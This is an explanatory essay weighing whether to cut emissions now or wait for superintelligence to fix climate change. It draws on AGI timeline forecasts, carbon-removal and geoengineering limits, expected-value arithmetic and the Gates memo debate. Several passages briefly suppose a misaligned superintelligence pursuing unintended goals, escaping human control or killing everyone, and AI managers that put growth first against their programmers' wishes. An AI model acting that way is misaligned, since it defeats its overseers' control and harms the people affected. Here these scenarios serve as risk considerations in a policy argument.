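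No treaty deals specifically with solar geoengineering. In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention agreed to avoid large-scale climate geoengineering until there was enough science to justify it, but the decision is not binding and the United States is not a member of the convention. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, countries could not even agree to set up a group of experts. Many African governments want an agreement never to use the technology. Later in 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment. In 2025 Florida made it a crime to release substances to alter the weather or sunlight, as part of a campaign heavily influenced by conspiracy theories about aircraft trails.

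The low cost makes these gaps more serious, because dozens of countries could afford $18 billion a year. A country that had just lost thousands of people in a heatwave might act without waiting for the others.

### What could superintelligence add?

The most obvious way to improve direct air capture would be to find a better chemical for trapping the carbon dioxide. In *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide removal reviews*, van der Spek, Bardow and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 800 papers and found no material that had clearly outperformed today's amine-based ones under real working conditions. They think a breakthrough could still cut costs sharply. Computers can already screen candidates, so AI could speed up the search, but any new material would still have to survive thousands of cycles of damp air and heat.

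Efficiency gains in carbon removal are limited. Taylor and colleagues write that carbon removal can have no equivalent of Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Chips could improve for decades because they started so far above the Landauer limit. Capture plants are already within a factor of ten of their own thermodynamic limit, so even a superintelligence could not make them a thousand times more efficient. It could, however, direct robots to build a thousand times as many plants, which would matter more. Solar power has grown enormously even though panels can't become ten times more efficient.

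With solar geoengineering, measuring a programme's effect on rainfall would probably be much harder than designing the aircraft and particles, because the weather varies so much from year to year. A cautious trial that cooled the planet by 0.1 °C could run for a decade before anyone could separate its effects from natural variation. Better climate models would help to choose a safer design. They might also help to settle whether the flights had caused a particular drought, but only if the affected country trusted whoever ran the models.

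There is also no technical answer to what the temperature should be. Russia might prefer a warmer planet than Bangladesh would. A superintelligence could propose a compromise, but governments would still have to accept it.

With these two methods, a rescue after the deadline could still prevent some harm, contrary to the claim that it would be no rescue at all. If a superintelligence arrived in 2033 and governments agreed to act on its advice, aircraft might be cooling the planet before 2040. People who would have died in heatwaves in the 2040s would live, and Greenland would lose less ice. Removal would come later and work more slowly, but it could make the cooling last without the aircraft. The claim is true of anything lost before the aircraft took off. It is partly true of the sea, which would keep rising, though more slowly, and of coral, whose water would be cooler but no less acidic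 until removal had caught up.

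## Should climate deadlines be treated as binding if superintelligence might arrive first?

Some forecasters close to AI development expect machines to take over AI research in 2027, while a large panel of experts expects AI to match top professionals at office work around 2050. On either forecast, the carbon budget for 1.5 °C will probably run out before AI could transform the world's power stations. The budget for 2 °C might last long enough. Waiting for AI makes sense only for someone very confident that it will come soon, stay under human control and be used to tackle climate change, and even then the cheapest emission cuts are worth making. But presenting any of these dates as a point of no return may weaken support for cuts once the date has passed.

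### How soon do forecasters expect it?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents estimated how likely most of the panel was to agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, an AI system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

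The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI this century. Assuming it comes, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century, the experts' forecasts work out to only about a one-in-five chance by 2039 and even odds in the late 2050s.

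The panel's forecasts may be too cautious. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher", one that would make a company rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI.

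Others fall in between. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives even odds that an AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple model to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. At a summit that month, Altman said early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. Hassabis and the AI researcher Yann LeCun questioned at the same summit whether current designs could reach AGI at all.

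These forecast dates also shift by years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. By November 2026, Eli Lifland had moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that other forecasters also mostly moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. A government that approved a coal plant because of one of these forecasts would still have the plant decades after the forecast had changed.

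### How long from capable AI to a different energy system?

Alexander estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. Building power stations and laying cables takes robots and construction as well as office work. In Binder's model, US energy production takes about four years to double after machines can do essentially every job.

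Heiman (2026), in *Don't Wait for AI to "Fix" the Climate Crisis*, expects a longer delay. She argues that even with a design for a hyper-efficient reactor, people would need decades to build the infrastructure and train operators. Robots could shorten that time.

A total delay of five years would require adoption and construction to overlap almost completely. Fifteen years would allow about ten for adoption and five for building. Adding these delays to the forecasts gives:

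| Forecast | AI arrives | With a 5-year delay | With a 15-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (all white-collar work) | About 2028 | 2033 | 2043 |
| Alexander (90% of knowledge-work jobs) | 2034 | 2039 | 2049 |
| Superforecasters, if AGI comes this century | 2047 | 2052 | 2062 |
| Experts, if AGI comes this century | 2050 | 2055 | 2065 |

At the 2026 rate of emissions, the carbon budgets that CSIRO reports would run out around 2030 for 1.5 °C, 2038 for 1.7 °C and 2050 for 2 °C. Even the earliest date in the table is too late for 1.5 °C, though it falls about five years before the 1.7 °C budget would run out. With the longer delay, only the 2 °C budget would remain. On the panel's median dates, AI would arrive after all three budgets had run out.

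If emissions stayed at today's level, they would add about 0.12 °C of warming by 2033 and about 0.55 °C by 2055. Solar geoengineering could take effect sooner than new power stations.

### When would waiting pay?

A simple example shows how confident someone would have to be in a technological rescue to justify delaying emissions cuts. Suppose that cutting emissions now costs C and prevents later damage D, and that there is a probability p that new technology will arrive in time to prevent the same damage for free.

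1. Cutting costs C whether or not the rescue comes.
2. Waiting costs nothing if the rescue comes and D if it doesn't, so its average cost is (1 − p)D.
3. Waiting is therefore cheaper only if (1 − p)D is less than C, which means that p must exceed 1 − C/D.

If the damage is three times the cost of preventing it, p must exceed two-thirds.

The chance that a superintelligence will fix the climate is lower than the chance that someone will build one. For instance, a person might give a 90% chance that it will arrive early enough, an 85% chance that it will then stay under human control, and an 85% chance that people will then use it to fix the climate. The chance of all three is about 65%.

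The early arrival of superintelligence doesn't guarantee a high chance of rescue from climate change, because there is serious doubt that people could control it. It might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Lifland, who expects AI very soon, also fears that people could lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months.

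However, misalignment does not always strengthen the case for cutting emissions. If an AI took over and ignored the climate, any people left would still benefit from earlier cuts, but the cuts would have been wasted if it killed everyone. Someone who thinks early extinction is likely therefore has less reason to spend money on the climate, but a very strong reason to spend it on AI safety.

AI that does what its owners want could also make the climate worse. In the lightly regulated economy Pueyo describes, this could happen even after engineers had learned to control a superintelligence's goals. Firms that reinvest the most grow fastest, so competition favours AI managers that put growth first, whatever their programmers preferred. These managers would waste very little but use the savings to grow further. A strict emissions cap could prevent this, which is a reason to have one in place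 before such an AI arrives.

### More realistic versions of the choice

The example assumes that a rescue would prevent all the damage. If it could prevent only 80%, because some species and reefs were already gone, the probability of rescue, p, would have to exceed 83% instead of 67% for waiting to be the better choice. If it could prevent less than two-thirds of the damage, waiting would be the worse choice even if rescue were certain.

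People can also make some cuts and postpone others. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. If there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will prevent all of that damage, the expected damage falls to $95, and any cut that costs less than $95 a tonne is still worthwhile. With a 90% chance, the limit falls to $19. Replacing a planned coal plant with cheaper solar power is worthwhile whatever the chance, but switching to an expensive synthetic jet fuel may not be.

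**Learning over time.** People will know more about AI in five years than they do now. Suppose that a programme of cuts costs $100 and prevents $300 of damage, and that the first five years account for a fifth of both. The chance of a complete rescue is 50%, and after five years everyone learns whether it is coming:

| Plan | Average cost, including damage |
|---|---|
| Wait throughout | $150 |
| Cut throughout | $100 |
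| Wait five years, then decide | $70 |
| Cut for five years, then decide | $60 |

The best plan is to start cutting emissions now and stop if superintelligence arrives and solves the problem. The chance to learn more reduces the value of committing to the whole programme, but the first five years of cuts still pay for themselves. The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that spending on long-lived equipment is irreversible, as emissions are, which is a reason to postpone the most expensive projects while making the cheap cuts.

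The AI progress that makes a rescue more likely would probably also make emission cuts cheaper. If the $100 programme cost only $40 in a world with fast AI, a government that had committed to it would lose less if the cuts proved unnecessary. Waiting throughout would then beat cutting throughout only if p exceeded 83%.

The best economic argument for delaying emissions cuts is that a cut costing $100 a tonne today might cost $20 after AI has improved the technology. This argument holds for technologies that improve through research, but many get cheaper because people build more of them. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of total production, so panels would have stayed expensive if every buyer had waited for the price to fall. Fast AI progress could also add to climate damage before it helped, if it set off an economic boom powered by fossil fuels.

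### Does expecting a rescue weaken efforts now?

Few voters or ministers will do this arithmetic, and the promise of a rescue may make them feel less urgency. Experiments on this effect, called mitigation deterrence, give mixed results.

Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) had nearly 1,000 Americans read about different ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. People who read about machines that capture it found climate change less threatening, which lowered their support for cutting emissions. Reading about planting trees did not make the threat seem smaller. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) gave more than 650 Germans a chance to buy carbon offsets, after telling some of them about solar geoengineering. Those told about it bought more offsets, perhaps because the idea alarmed them.

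A survey of corn farmers in the American Midwest by Maaz Gardezi and J. Gordon Arbuckle (2020) is closer to the AI case because it measured general faith in technology. Farmers with more of that faith were less supportive of adapting to climate change and more willing to put it off. This is only a correlation, and it concerns adaptation rather than emission cuts. Still, AI seems more likely to reassure people than to alarm them, because a helpful superintelligence is more appealing than acid droplets in the stratosphere.

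Governments and companies matter more than individuals here, and nobody can run a controlled experiment on them. Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson (2020) argued from the history of climate policy that successive technological promises, including carbon capture and later carbon removal, had each made slower emissions cuts look acceptable. Their account is plausible, but it can't establish what governments would have done without the promises. Schmidt's advice to bet on AI fits the same pattern.

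Asayama and Hulme (2019), in *Engineering climate debt*, compare relying on later remedies to subprime mortgage lending. People who delay emissions cuts build up an "emissions debt", which they plan to repay with carbon removal. If they use solar geoengineering to mask the warming in the meantime, they add a "temperature debt". Repaying the emissions debt from five more years at today's rate would cost about $22 trillion at $100 a tonne, or about $2 trillion if AI cut the price to $10. Anyone who waits for AI is counting on that fall in price, much as subprime borrowers counted on house prices continuing to rise.

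Climate targets set for a distant year can encourage reliance on future technology. Imperial College London's *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations* reports that Joeri Rogelj and colleagues object to strategies that aim only at the temperature in 2100, because these could allow dangerous warming in the next few decades and then rely on carbon removal to reverse it.

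### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

In October 2025, just before a UN climate summit in Brazil, Bill Gates published the best-known recent case against putting climate targets first. His memo, *Three tough truths about climate*, argues that climate change will not end civilisation, that temperature is a poor measure of progress, and that health and prosperity are the best defence. Gates thinks that a focus on near-term emissions goals diverts money from better uses, but he also says that every tenth of a degree of warming prevented is hugely beneficial, and he doesn't propose waiting for a superintelligence.

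Gates's best example is Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. Since 2000 it has spent $22 billion and prevented 19 million deaths, at a little over $1,000 each, but its budget for the next five years is 25% smaller. Gates also cites research from the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab, which found that expected economic growth in poor countries would more than halve the projected deaths from climate change this century. Worland (2025) reports in *There's More Than Meets the Eye in Bill Gates's Climate Memo* that Gates told journalists he would accept another 0.1 °C of warming to get rid of malaria.

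If that were the choice, it would be hard to disagree with him, since malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children, but money rarely moves so freely between the two causes. In Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather notes that the world spent about $2 trillion on clean energy in a year, mostly in middle-income countries. Cancelling a wind farm in China would not pay for vaccines in Malawi. Everything Gavi has spent since 2000 equals about four days of that clean-energy spending, so the world could fully fund vaccines without noticeably slowing the energy transition.

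Gates's argument is stronger for foreign aid, where a ministry may have to choose between a solar farm and a vaccination campaign. Hausfather agrees that some of the money now spent on cutting emissions in the poorest countries might do more good if it went to adaptation or disease control.

Katharine Hayhoe, another climate scientist in the discussion, objects to treating climate change as a separate problem. She calls it a hole in every other bucket because it worsens hunger, disease and poverty. Kim Cobb of Brown University adds that dependence on fossil fuels is itself a huge threat to health. Closing a coal plant also gives its neighbours cleaner air, and they keep that benefit even if a superintelligence fixes the climate later. The benefit therefore offsets part of the cost of cutting emissions now.

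The memo also omits tipping points, as Worland points out. According to Deccan Herald's *Bill Gates says climate change will not lead to humanity's demise* (2025), Gates said in 2021 that when corals die off, "they never come back". Wealth can't replace a lost species, even though it can help a family cope with heat by buying an air conditioner. In *How to Measure Climate Progress*, the economist Gernot Wagner calls the memo "less blueprint than Rorschach test" because anyone can quote the parts they like.

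Poor countries can sometimes grow richer while cutting emissions. CSIRO reports that 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions while growing in 2016–2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. But those economies produce only 26% of the world's fossil emissions, and India's emissions are still rising by more than 4% a year.

### What happens when a deadline passes?

In 2018 the IPCC reported that warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Newspapers turned the early end of that range into a warning that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how this happened. Governments first agreed to avoid "dangerous" climate change and later expressed that aim as a temperature limit. Scientists converted the limit into a carbon budget, and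 others divided the budget by yearly emissions to get a countdown clock.

Asayama and colleagues warn that a tight deadline tempts governments to extend it. A government could say it had met a temperature target as long as temperatures eventually fell back to it. It could also use solar geoengineering to delay the deadline without cutting emissions. They also worry that talk of an emergency could help justify authoritarian rule, and that people will stop trusting climate scientists if a deadline passes without a visible disaster.

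Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) looks back at one of several climate deadlines. A 2017 essay in *Nature* had warned that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions did not start to fall by 2020. That was roughly right for 1.5 °C, since the world can no longer avoid an overshoot, but later cuts are still worth making.

The criticism of deadlines is convincing about the science but less so about the politics. Asayama and colleagues have no measurements of how much a missed deadline reduces trust, and they acknowledge that the 12-year warning helped to inspire school strikes and the Green New Deal proposal. Mike Hulme, one of the paper's authors, goes further in his response to Gates, *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’* (Hulme, 2025). He calls control of the global temperature a poor policy target and prefers a wider set of goals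 for human and ecological welfare, but these also give a government more ways to claim success while its emissions rise.

A climate deadline can be legally binding even if it doesn't mark a point of no return. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period about 12 years ahead. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting these limits were unlawful, and it didn't have to find that missing a limit would be catastrophic.

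A law like this could also allow for advances in AI. Parliament could loosen a limit once carbon removal plants were running and auditors had measured how much they stored, but not because a company had predicted them. The limits would stand unless the technology arrived, in which case the country would save money on its remaining emissions cuts.

### Does AI matter more than everything else?

Some people who expect superintelligence soon think climate policy hardly matters by comparison. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) over the next century at about one in ten from misaligned AI and one in a thousand from climate change. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, how people handle it could matter far more than a tenth of a degree of warming.

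This is a good argument for a young researcher choosing a career, or for a donor with no commitments. It is much weaker for governments, which can regulate AI and close coal plants at the same time, with different officials and mostly different money. Ord's comparison also leaves out most climate damage, because a disaster that killed 50 million people would not count as existential if civilisation recovered.

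Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He warns against any plan that depends on the crucial events happening that year and has no fallback if they take longer. He was writing about AI safety, but the same applies to climate policy. Emission cuts are useful mainly if AI comes late or disappoints, when people would have nothing else to fall back on.

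### What would change people's minds?

People who would wait for superintelligence and people who would cut emissions now can agree on all the climate science. They disagree mostly about how quickly superintelligence could change physical equipment, how much of the climate damage later technology could repair, and whether governments would keep their promises to make up for a delay.

Progress on construction sites would be a stronger reason to wait than another mathematical proof. If robots built a transformer factory or a long power line with little human help, and the 128-week wait for large transformers fell to a few months, the shorter delay in the table would look realistic. Cheap carbon removal at full-size plants would show that people could later remove the excess carbon they had emitted. Reliable ways to check an AI's goals would raise the chance that it stayed under control. If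 all of this happened, governments could reasonably postpone their most expensive emissions cuts.

People who are relying on AI should become less confident if it does most office work for several years and power lines still take as long to build. They should also reconsider if AI makes clean power much cheaper but owners keep their coal plants running, or if governments start citing AI forecasts to justify weakening their targets.
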